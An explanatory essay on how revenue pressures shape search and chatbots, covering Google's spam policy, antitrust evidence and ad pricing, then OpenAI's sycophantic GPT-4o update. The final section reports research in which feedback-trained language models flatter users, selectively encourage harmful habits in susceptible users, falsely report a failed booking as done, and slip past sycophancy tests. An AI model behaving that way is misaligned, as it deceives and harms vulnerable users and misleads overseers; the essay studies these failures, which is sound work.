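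Publishers objected that Google's anti-spam policy punished an ordinary source of income. According to The Current, the case began with a complaint by the German media company ActMeraki in April 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. The Commission said the policy seemed to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", as quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). The legal test is whether publishers get fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to Google Search, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). Google called the inquiry misguided.

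Google then made partial concessions. By May 2026 it had offered the EU changes for news sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). In August, Google announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that manual actions under the policy would no longer change what people see when they search from the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, describes this as an attempt to settle the case, which could have led to a fine of up to 10% of global turnover.

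In the European Economic Area, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that it eventually has to rank on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that this may have much the same effect as a penalty on a coupon section whose rank came from the rest of the site. But the same page can now rank well in Berlin and disappear in Boston. Researchers could use that difference to test whether the manual penalties improve results for users, which neither Google nor the publishers have shown.

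Both sides have a fair point. Being hosted by a university doesn't make a loan review more reliable, though readers may well assume it does. But the company that decides which commercial pages count as spam also sells the ads above them, and a publisher that loses its ranking may have to buy those ads to get its visitors back.

### A year of product-review searches

The best outside evidence on whether these efforts work comes from Bevendorff and colleagues. They built 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from two public lists of product categories, and collected the top 20 organic results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, and analysed 6.6 million results in all.

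For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine, over a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages. ChatNoir ranks pages with BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often the query words appear in it, giving rare words more weight and correcting for page length.

| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
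| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| The whole page collection | 2.35% | 7% |

Some of the gap between the search engines and the page collection exists because the search engines returned what people wanted. People who type "best headphones" want reviews, and reviews tend to contain affiliate links. The comparison with ChatNoir is more informative but has the same problem, since ChatNoir also returned fewer reviews than the search engines did. Half of the sites it returned most often were web shops.

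The researchers classified the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results and found only one that specialized in authentic product tests. Fourteen were magazines or newspapers that also published reviews, seven were review farms, and four were spam. Bing and DuckDuckGo did worse, with 14 and 19 spam sites respectively.

Pages in higher positions also had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between position and the average number of links was −0.99, where −1 would mean that the number falls in a perfect straight line down the results. The researchers calculated this from the averages at each of the 20 positions, which removes nearly all the variation between individual pages, and they state that affiliate links can't predict where a particular page will rank. The result also doesn't mean that Google rewards affiliate links. Site owners who earn a commission have more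 reason to work on their ranking, and that alone could produce the pattern.

The amount of spam rose and fell over the year. The helpful content update of August 2022 and the product review update of September had the largest effect, and several spam sites disappeared from Google's results. Pages with very many affiliate links became rarer after September and again after the updates of February and April 2023, but gradually returned between updates. In the last two collections, the relationship between position and affiliate links weakened on Google, from about 0.2 fewer links per position to 0.07, but the study ended too soon to show whether this would last. On Bing, which started from a much higher level, the number of links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August.

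Text quality did not recover in the same way. The researchers tracked the share of distinct words on each page, which drops when a page repeats itself, and found that it declined on all three search engines.

The researchers also noticed that magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites, and that some spam sites had started as seemingly genuine review pages before they switched to copying Amazon search results in bulk. Both observations fit the practices that Google banned the following spring.

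### What people made of the study

404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* quotes a claim from the study's abstract that "the majority of all search results" use affiliate marketing. By the study's own counts, 29% of Google's results did. The claim can only be true of product reviews, which made up 54% of those results. Even if every page with affiliate links was a review, just over half of the reviews (29 out of 54) would have had them.

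Google replied that the study had found the opposite of what the headlines said. According to Search Engine Roundtable, its search spokesperson quoted the study's statement that Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" on affiliate spam. He counted two spam sites at the start of the study's chart of common websites and one at the end, and noted that the data did not cover several later updates. The trade press mostly agreed with him. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* compared the results to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

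Google is right on the narrow point. But the paper also concludes that search engines seem to be losing the contest, and a modest improvement over 13 months is weak evidence about the decade before. The study began when complaints were already common, so it can't compare its results with an earlier, supposedly better period.

Google told Confino that the study looked only at product reviews, which don't reflect the quality of search as a whole. This objection is also fair, because spammers earn most from reviews, and searches for a bus timetable should contain less spam. The study was also limited by its use of Startpage, which leaves out Google's ads and personalized results, and by a method for recognizing reviews that was right 79% of the time. Most importantly, it used affiliate links and repetitive wording as proxies for bad pages and didn't ask users whether they had found good products.

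### Whether search as a whole got worse

To show a general decline, someone would have to judge the results for a broad sample of queries by one standard, repeatedly, over many years. Google has raters who could do this and presumably has much of the data. Outsiders have nothing comparable, and no later study seems to have repeated the work of Bevendorff and colleagues over a similar period or extended it to other kinds of queries.

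Most of the other evidence doesn't show whether search results got worse over time. Google told Confino that numerous third parties had found its results much better than those of its competitors, and the judge in the US antitrust case also thought Google's search was the best available, but both could be right even if every search engine got worse. Heavy use is also weak evidence of quality, because people search more when a search fails, as Bing's faulty experiment showed. Surveys of satisfaction would help, but people's expectations change over the years, and they can't take into account good pages that the search engine never showed them.

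There is good evidence that product-review results contain heavy commercial spam and that improvements have been short-lived. No one has demonstrated a decline across all of search, or the large improvement that Google claims. The complaints deserve some weight because millions of people are comparing their searches with what they remember, but they are mostly about the kinds of search where the spam is found.

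Search quality is also getting harder to study through organic results. Schwartz (2026) reports in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* that AI Overviews, the written answers at the top of the page, appear on 80% of Google searches. If someone reads a wrong answer there and stops, the links below are little help, even if they are perfect.

### Spammers, the web and Google's own interests

During the study, spam in the results fell after Google's updates and rose again between them, which suggests that site owners were adapting. If Google were slowly relaxing its standards to earn more, we would expect a steady decline in quality. Still, Google decides how often to update its rankings and how much to spend on that work, so persistent spam can also reflect its priorities.

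A second cause is that the web itself changed. The best sign of this is the decline in vocabulary, because it appeared on all three search engines at once. ChatGPT came out during the study, in November 2022, and the researchers suspected that some pages were AI-generated, but they did not test for this. Search itself causes some of these changes, though. Magazines set up review sections because those sections rank well in search results, and site owners now also write pages to influence AI assistants.

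The search engine's own incentives are the hardest to isolate. Since 2003 Google has also sold ads on other people's websites through AdSense, keeping part of the income. It can therefore earn money a second time when it sends someone to a shallow page full of these ads. In 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its dominance in advertising technology (Kirkwood, 2025, *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*).

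Some of Google's actions went against this incentive. Panda demoted content farms that made their money from advertising. The page layout update demoted sites that made people scroll "past a slew of ads" (Google, 2012), and Google presumably sold many of those ads. The income from them did not stop Google from acting, though it might have delayed the updates. Google did not hold its own results page to the same standard, since in 2016 it allowed a fourth ad at the top.

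Income from ads on the results page is probably the stronger temptation. Poor organic results make ads look better, as the bug at Bing showed, so a search company loses less from spam than its users do. Comparing search engines can't settle whether this matters, because Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo all depend on ad revenue. ChatNoir doesn't, but hardly anyone optimizes pages for a research engine, so its cleaner results may have nothing to do with its funding. A subscription search engine popular enough to attract spammers would be a better test.

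In July 2026, the European Commission concluded in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google ranks its own services, including those for shopping, flights and hotels, more favourably than those of competitors. The European Commission (2026) fined Google a total of €890 million for this and a second decision, and Google can appeal. The decision shows that a regulator with access to the company's files found commercial interests influencing the ranking, as Brin and Page had expected in 1998. It does not show that Google tolerated spam in the ordinary results, because it concerns only how Google ranks its own services against competitors' services.

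## 2019 to 2026: what the antitrust case revealed about revenue and search quality

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google for illegally protecting a monopoly in search, and another group of states sued in December. The suits were about the contracts that make Google the default search engine on most phones and browsers, so whether its results had got worse was a side issue. But they forced Google to hand over internal emails and slides, which are the best public evidence of how a search company weighs revenue against its users' interests. Judge Amit Mehta held a nine-week trial in the fall of 2023 and admitted more than 3,500 exhibits.

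### The revenue shortfall of February 2019

Google had become used to steady growth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Mehta's ruling on whether Google broke the law, reproduces an internal chart of revenue growth on Google.com. Growth was between about 20% and 22% in eight of the nine years to 2018. Less and less of it came from people searching more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*, a set of slides arguing one side of the case, quotes a 2018 Google presentation in which revenue per thousand searches had become "the dominant growth driver". Some people at Google were uneasy about this. The list of exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023) includes an internal document from November 2018 whose title calls relying on one ads team for 20% more revenue per search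 "a Fragile Strategy".

Early in 2019, Google's search revenue fell behind plan. At a meeting on February 1, finance staff asked the search team to raise its targets for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany to match the revenue plan. They wanted three or four million more users, against a worldwide target of 1.85 billion. *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019), an email thread that became a trial exhibit, records three search executives discussing how to respond. Shashi Thakur refused to commit to such a precise number because he had no way to fine-tune how many people used Google. He wrote that the ads team could adjust a model to get more revenue per search but search had nothing comparable, and that "there was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

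On February 5 Jerry Dischler, a senior ads executive, and a colleague declared a "Code Yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. Their announcement, *search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), lists three causes of the shortfall. Searches were growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers, possibly in part because of Google's Chrome browser. The ads team was slightly behind the previous year's schedule in launching changes that raise revenue. Some advertisers and industries, including financial services and cars, were spending less than expected.

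Dischler asked the search and Chrome teams to each name one person to lead an urgent analysis of the missing searches. A core group would meet three times a week, and the emergency would end once revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the year's launch targets looked achievable. He asked the recipients to keep the message to themselves, partly because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

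According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), the Code Yellow emergency lasted seven weeks, and Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why searches had slowed.

### Why Gomes objected to counting searches

Ben Gomes, then the head of search, wrote to Fox and Thakur the morning after the announcement. He agreed with Thakur that they were "getting too close to the money". He thought it was fine for his team to help investigate why searches were falling, but not to help with lost revenue. It seemed healthy to him to want more searches and users, but he was "getting concerned that growth is all we are thinking about." He said he could be persuaded either way.

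The argument had started with the request for more daily users. On February 2, Thakur explained the problem by comparing Google to a shopping mall. Each store is a task a user wants to finish, each product viewed is a search, and each purchase is a click on an ad. His team wanted people to visit the mall often and leave each store quickly. Someone who finds the right product sooner looks at fewer products, so better search could mean fewer searches, at least for a while. He expected the number of searches to recover in the long run as people came back more often. But he saw no way to optimize closely for that number without abandoning the work on efficiency.

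Nick Fox was more sympathetic to the ads team. He compared search to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team, which was responsible for price, worked on it systematically and felt that the search team was doing too little about quantity. Fox still thought the search team's approach was right. He wrote that the ads team's methods produced strong revenue growth but also "2.5 screens of ads" on some phone searches.

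Two days later the discussion turned to a company goal to increase commercial searches, the kind that attract ads, by 2% in 2019. That evening Thakur reported that a colleague wanted the growth figures removed from the official goals, fearing they would leak and raise investors' expectations. Fox still wanted the teams to agree on what they were doing. He suggested that his colleagues add up the changes that increased commercial searches and leave out those that reduced them by making search more efficient. Thakur asked how they could leave anything out when it was the same product and the same user. He was pointing to a subtle form of Goodhart's law. If only the changes that add searches count toward a team's goal, the team will tend to put more people on those, even though it can still make improvements that reduce searches.

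Google ended the emergency in March. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran advertising and was Gomes's peer, praised the engineers' "heroic" work. But he wrote to Gomes that the number of searches was still weak and that the year's plan would need "drastic steps on the query side."

Gomes was annoyed and drafted a reply, probably the email dated March 23 on the exhibit list. Most of the people he had for search, apart from those on Google's voice assistant, had gone into projects aimed at growth, he wrote, and he worried that Google was not investing enough in research. He also pointed out that it would be easy to increase searches in the short term in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction or improvements to the ranking. He showed the draft to colleagues but never sent it to Raghavan. (In Goodwin's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’*, the February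 and March emails appear together under March, which makes the first warning look like a reaction to the whole episode. Gomes wrote it within a day of the announcement.)

Google called Gomes as a witness in October 2023 to describe its progress in search, and the government's lawyer questioned him about these emails. He testified that he had been "discussing things we would never do, like turn off spell correction". I find this convincing because, in context, the list reads as an argument against judging his team by the number of searches, and nobody in the exchange proposes doing anything on it. He also testified that he "did not care for queries as a metric", because a better product should help people find answers quickly.

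After the draft, Gomes and Raghavan met and agreed to replace the count of searches with a metric based on groups of searches. Thakur had described a similar metric in February, a count of tasks per daily user that his team was still developing. Such a metric counts three searches for the same task as one, so a page that fails and makes people search again no longer looks like a success. About a year later Gomes left his post, and Raghavan eventually took charge of both search and advertising.

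### What changed in Chrome and on phones

In late April and early May 2019, executives from ads, search and Chrome discussed a change to Chrome's address bar that had been live for seven months. In the thread, which includes *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), they agreed that the change made Chrome better for users. It also led people to search less, and the ads team wanted those searches back.

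Anil Sabharwal of Chrome had been willing to undo the change but now proposed alternatives. His team would release two new kinds of search suggestion the next day and test an address bar that showed more search suggestions and placed them nearer the top. He argued that these alternatives would raise revenue and be good for users. He also wrote that, in hindsight, his team would probably not have launched the original improvement until it could be balanced with changes that added searches.

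The clearest evidence of objective drift in the emails concerns launch decisions in the browser. All the teams, including ads, had approved the original change. After the shortfall, Sabharwal called it a "cultural shift" to look for work that was good for both users and the number of searches. Some features could still reduce searches, but he expected others to make up for the loss. Such a rule doesn't necessarily make any feature worse, but it can delay or block a useful one that reduces revenue.

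Dischler replied on May 3 that this wasn't enough. Google was about to miss investors' expectations again, and the sales team would miss its quota for the second quarter in a row. He asked his colleagues to reconsider undoing the change, or to find quick adjustments that would increase searches. But he also wrote that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and didn't want to "poison the culture of any team". The thread ends before the executives reach a decision.

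Dischler also mentioned that the search team was helping to launch a new phone layout sooner, by the end of May, and that it would be "very revenue positive". That same month, Google introduced the black "Ad" label on phones. He didn't describe the layout, so its link to the label is inferred from the dates. If that inference is right, Google knew that the redesign would raise revenue and brought it forward to help meet a quarterly target. Dischler didn't explain where the extra revenue would come from, and the quieter label may have accounted for only part of it.

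### The 2020 test of worse search results

In 2020 Google measured how much money it would lose if its search results got worse. For about three months it degraded some large components of its ranking system, including Navboost, which uses records of past clicks, and Synonyms, which matches words of similar meaning. Paragraph 134 of the court's opinion describes the experiment.

Quality fell by one point of IS, the information satisfaction score that Google derives from human raters. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index entirely would lower the score by about half a point, so the decline in the experiment was about twice as large. In a transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), lawyers refer to an expert's estimate that Google was 3.9 points ahead of Bing in March 2022. The decline was about a quarter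 of that lead, or a larger share if another expert was right that the estimate was too high.

Search revenue worldwide fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%. Mehta concluded from this that Google could make search significantly worse without losing significant revenue. He treated the result as direct evidence of monopoly power, comparing the power to raise prices with the ability "to degrade product quality without concern of losing consumers" (pp. 154–155). He also relied on Google's admission that it doesn't consider whether a change to search will send users to particular competitors.

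There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. In the later passage Mehta writes that Google "would not lose search revenue", which rounds a loss of up to 1% down to nothing. Google's ad revenue from search was more than $146 billion in 2021, so at that scale the loss would be

0.0066 × $146 billion ≈ $1.0 billion

0.0099 × $146 billion ≈ $1.4 billion

a year. That is a good reason to keep quality up, unless lowering it saves or earns more. Nayak also warned that the relationship might not stay linear, because a much larger decline could drive away many more people.

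Three months is also a short time for users to leave. People's willingness to click on ads took months to settle in Google's experiments, and trust in search results may change even more slowly. Revenue may understate the harm to users. The bug at Bing made ads look better in comparison with poor results, and the same effect could have offset some of Google's lost revenue. Paragraph 134 gives no figures for repeated searches, ad clicks or satisfaction that would help separate these effects.

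Still, the result makes the 1998 warning more concrete. A company that watched only revenue would have had trouble noticing a drop in quality equivalent to losing two Wikipedias, because the drop changed revenue by less than 1%, while Google expected revenue to grow by around 20% each year. Google detected the drop because it ran a controlled experiment and measured quality separately.

### How Google raised the price of ads

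The ads team could raise revenue more dependably by changing the auction than by finding more searches. The winner's price depends on the runner-up's score, so Google can charge the winner more by raising that score.

Google called one method squashing. It raises the predicted click rate of the runner-up. In the earlier example, Ad A, with a click rate of 5%, paid $1.20 a click to stay ahead of Ad B, which bid $3.00 and had a click rate of 2%. Suppose Google now treats B's click rate as 2.5%. B's score rises to

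$3.00 × 0.025 = $0.075

and A pays $0.075 / 0.05 = $1.50. The ads are the same and appear in the same order, but the winner pays 25% more.

Dischler testified that squashing was mainly meant to stop a few large advertisers from winning every auction, but Mehta found that the evidence didn't support this. After the change, Google showed the same ads on about 95% of queries, and 88% of its revenue came from queries where the ads in the top placement stayed the same. Employees also called the outcome desirable when prices went up and undesirable when the order of the ads changed instead.

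Google also charged for formats, the extra text and links that make an ad larger and more informative. They cost nothing extra at first, but in 2017 Google began raising their price. In one experiment, it charged 15% of advertisers much more for six weeks and found that half of the initial revenue gain lasted. Google admitted in an internal document that it had "no way to say what formats should cost". Format pricing accounted for about 20% of text-ad revenue per thousand queries by the time Google dropped it.

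Google replaced it in 2019 with a randomized auction, which occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads so that the runner-up wins. An advertiser can protect its position by bidding more. Before the launch, Google expected prices for the top ad to rise by 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones, excluding searches for a particular website. Two months after the launch, revenue was still 5.74% higher. By February 2020, according to the court, the leading advertiser had to bid 370% more than the runner-up to guarantee its place.

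When Google raised ad prices, it measured how much of the revenue gain remained after advertisers adjusted their bids, and typically found about half. A change that raised revenue by 6% at first would leave it about 3% higher. Showing too many ads could lose Google much more, because users' learning could turn a gain into a loss. Google therefore had good reason to prefer higher prices to more ads. This spared users some ads but still affected them a little. For example, when the auction swaps two ads at random, the user sees the one that Google scored lower.

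Most advertisers didn't know that Google was responsible for the price increases. Google kept the increases small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly fluctuations, and in its own research, advertisers facing price changes blamed themselves, their competitors or the season 85% of the time. Google used these adjustments to meet revenue targets, and the court cites one format-pricing launch made in direct response to a Code Yellow.

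Google argued in its defense that its ads had become more valuable. Its expert pointed out that their click rate had risen from 10% in 2011 to over 30% in 2021. Mehta accepted that this might partly reflect better ads but thought the growth of online shopping and phones could also explain it. Less noticeable ad labels are another possible cause.

The court did find that Google had worsened the product it sells to advertisers. In 2014 Google stopped letting advertisers opt out of having their ads matched to misspellings of their keywords, although those who had opted out represented about 25% of ad revenue. In 2020 it removed rarer searches from the reports that list the searches where advertisers' ads appeared. For JPMorgan Chase, the share of keywords missing from these reports rose from about 5% to 20%. Advertisers had few alternatives, and several large advertisers testified that Bing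 had too few users for them to spend much more there.

### The court's view of search quality

In the same opinion, Mehta calls Google "the industry's highest quality search engine". In paragraphs 126 to 128, he cites praise from Apple, Mozilla and phone companies, and a long list of Google's innovations. He found that Google was far ahead on phones but that Bing was about as good on desktop computers.

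In 2017 Google found that Bing delivered its first result sooner 98% of the time, so it began a project that succeeded in speeding up its own pages. Google also says it sets goals every year to raise its IS score, according to a court filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*.

The government argued that Google's lack of competition had made it complacent. Its evidence included slower pages, complaints from employees, and a period in which Google's index of web pages stagnated and shrank. On pages 246 and 247, Mehta called these isolated examples and wrote that "Google has not sat still despite its dominant market share." He did not find that the contracts had discouraged Google from innovating in search. He acknowledged one clear case of Google innovating under pressure, its launch of the chatbot Bard after Microsoft added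 a chatbot to Bing.

These findings are compatible with the 2020 experiment, because a company can have the best product and still be able to make it worse, particularly if its competitors can't easily reach its users. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement, almost four times its other search-related costs combined. It handled 89.2% of US searches, and 94.9% of those on phones. A search engine's being the best is also little evidence of how its quality has changed over time, or of how good one with different incentives might have become.

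Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had previously run ads at Google, founded the search engine Neeva to earn money from subscriptions, but it closed within four years. Google blamed the subscription model. Judge Mehta put much of the blame on Neeva's inability to become a preset option on any phone, so its failure doesn't show whether a search engine without ads would serve users better.

### The rulings and the appeals

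On August 5, 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had broken US antitrust law by using exclusive contracts to maintain monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside the results. He based his finding on search mostly on Google's market share and how hard it is to compete with Google. He called the government's direct evidence of monopoly power, which includes the 2020 experiment, limited.

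In September 2025 the judge ruled on remedies and refused to make Google sell Chrome. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, its browser or its AI assistant Gemini, but it can still pay to be the default. It must share parts of its search index and some data about how people use its results with qualified competitors. It must also disclose important changes to its ad auctions, a requirement that addresses the price increases advertisers had failed to notice. None of the remedies requires Google to measure or publish the quality of its organic results.

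Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states appealed the following month. Google particularly objects to sharing its data, which, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, would include a spam score for every indexed page and the date Google first saw it. Google argues that competitors would benefit from decades of its work and that spammers could use the data to learn how its systems operate. The concern about spammers is also why it kept the signals behind Penguin secret.

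### Whether revenue changed the ranking

Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse* correctly explains that people who have to search several times can see more ads. But its headline overstates the evidence in the trial exhibits, which don't show that Google made its organic results worse so that people would search more.

The emails from the antitrust case show that advertising put pressure on Google's search team. The head of search thought that advertising had too much influence on his team's work, and executives discussed making Chrome worse for users to meet a quarterly target. The 2020 experiment shows that Google could have lowered the quality of its results considerably without losing much revenue. But the experiment was temporary, and nobody has shown that Google deliberately lowered the quality of its regular search results. The closest example in the emails is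 the plan to rank searches higher among the suggestions in Chrome's address bar, which did not involve the ranking of web pages.

The absence of such evidence carries some weight, because the government had millions of pages from Google and a strong reason to present any email in which someone lowered the quality of organic results for money. But the search for evidence was incomplete, because Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages and the case was mainly about contracts.

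According to The Star, a Google spokesperson said during the trial that neither the company's ad systems nor the ads on a page affect the organic results. Nothing in the exhibits contradicts this, but the statement covers only how Google ranks results, not what its engineers work on. Gomes complained in March 2019 that growth projects had taken most of his staff. If he was right, the pursuit of revenue could have made search worse than it would otherwise have been, even if no one changed the ranking, because fewer people were working to improve it.

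## 2022 to 2025: assistants trained on approval and judged by return visits

OpenAI showed no ads in ChatGPT for its first three years, so advertisers can't explain the flattering update of April 2025. But OpenAI was under other pressure, because it was losing money, kept raising more from investors, and needed ever more people to use ChatGPT and pay for it.

### How OpenAI came to count return visits

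*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The decision was controversial inside OpenAI because its researchers were used to judging a product by whether it impressed people, and some asked why it mattered if anyone used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

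Return visits are a reasonable measure, much like sessions per user at Bing, and OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that people who return must find ChatGPT useful. But some users return because they enjoy ChatGPT's company, which is seldom why people go back to a search engine.

User approval was also part of the training. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they picked. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it were hardly better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. One person who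 worked on the model said the effect on daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The Journal attributes all of this to unnamed people and doesn't give the size of the bump.

### The April 2025 update

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated people too readily and did too much to keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released HH anyway and finished rolling it out on April 25.

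OpenAI published two explanations of the model's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

On May 2, OpenAI was more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In combination, OpenAI believed, they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't.)

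It is easy to see how harmless changes could add up to this. Take two answers to someone with a bad business idea, with made-up scores. The candid answer gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, and the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.15, the candid answer wins comfortably:

candid: 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.74

flattering: 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.645

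Now suppose a second change, which another team tested separately, also puts a weight of 0.15 on something that favours the same answers equally. With both changes in place, the primary signal has a weight of only 0.7:

candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Either change would have passed review, but together they reverse the order.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no test for it. Its hands-on testers had not flagged sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

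OpenAI also rolled back only as far as GG, the update from late March, which it described as a version with more balanced responses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in math, science and coding.

OpenAI also changed how it approves launches. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for interested users, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, and the new rule on blocking releases directly addresses what went wrong in April. But OpenAI has to apply that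 rule itself while under pressure to grow, and outsiders can't see when it does.

OpenAI's own accounts document the extra signal, the favourable A/B tests and the decision to overrule the testers, but only the Times's unnamed sources say that HH did best on daily return visits. OpenAI appears to have wanted a popular model and to have used measurements that couldn't distinguish popularity from flattery. Nobody has published evidence that it wanted the model to flatter users.

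### Code orange and code red

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users found the new model cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo included the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Google's finance staff had made a similar request to its search team in 2019, but at OpenAI the product chief made it himself. That same month OpenAI also reported that it had cut the share of GPT-5's answers that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%.

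On December 1 Altman went further and declared a "code red". In a memo, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off other work, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). So OpenAI put keeping its users ahead of earning money from ads, at least for the six weeks or so until it announced its first ad test.

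According to the Journal, Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. The Journal plausibly inferred that he wanted to rely more on the kind of training that had made 4o sycophantic. But "better use" could also mean more careful use, and OpenAI says it had already adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

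When OpenAI announced the ad test in January 2026, it also said that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", as quoted by PPC Land (2026). This is consistent with all the reporting, because the October goal concerned how many people use ChatGPT each day, and a company can pursue that goal without trying to make them stay longer. Someone who opens the app every evening for five minutes of reassurance adds as much to the daily user count as someone who gets an hour of work done.

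OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab points out that such correlations don't show cause. Lonely people may use chatbots more. Even so, the correlation makes it hard to treat frequent use as a sign that the product is doing people good.

### Training a model on its users' approval

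Experiments can show what happens when a developer puts much more weight on approval than OpenAI did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. They repeated the training after each new round of conversations.

The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice on risky decisions, and politics. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behaved well in nearly all of them at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging people to use drugs and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking setting, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through.

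At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic, so the researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. The model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

We should expect training on approval to produce models that encourage some users and are honest with others. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 approve only of encouragement, and the other 980 only of honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the groups apart and respond accordingly gets all 1,000. In an A/B test, it would look about 2% better than the honest model.

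Such a model is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI's remedy of adding sycophancy tests would therefore catch a model like HH, which flattered everybody, more easily than one that had learned whom to flatter. The susceptible groups may also be small. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people but far too small a share to affect an average.

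Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's test scores but had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the error but began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

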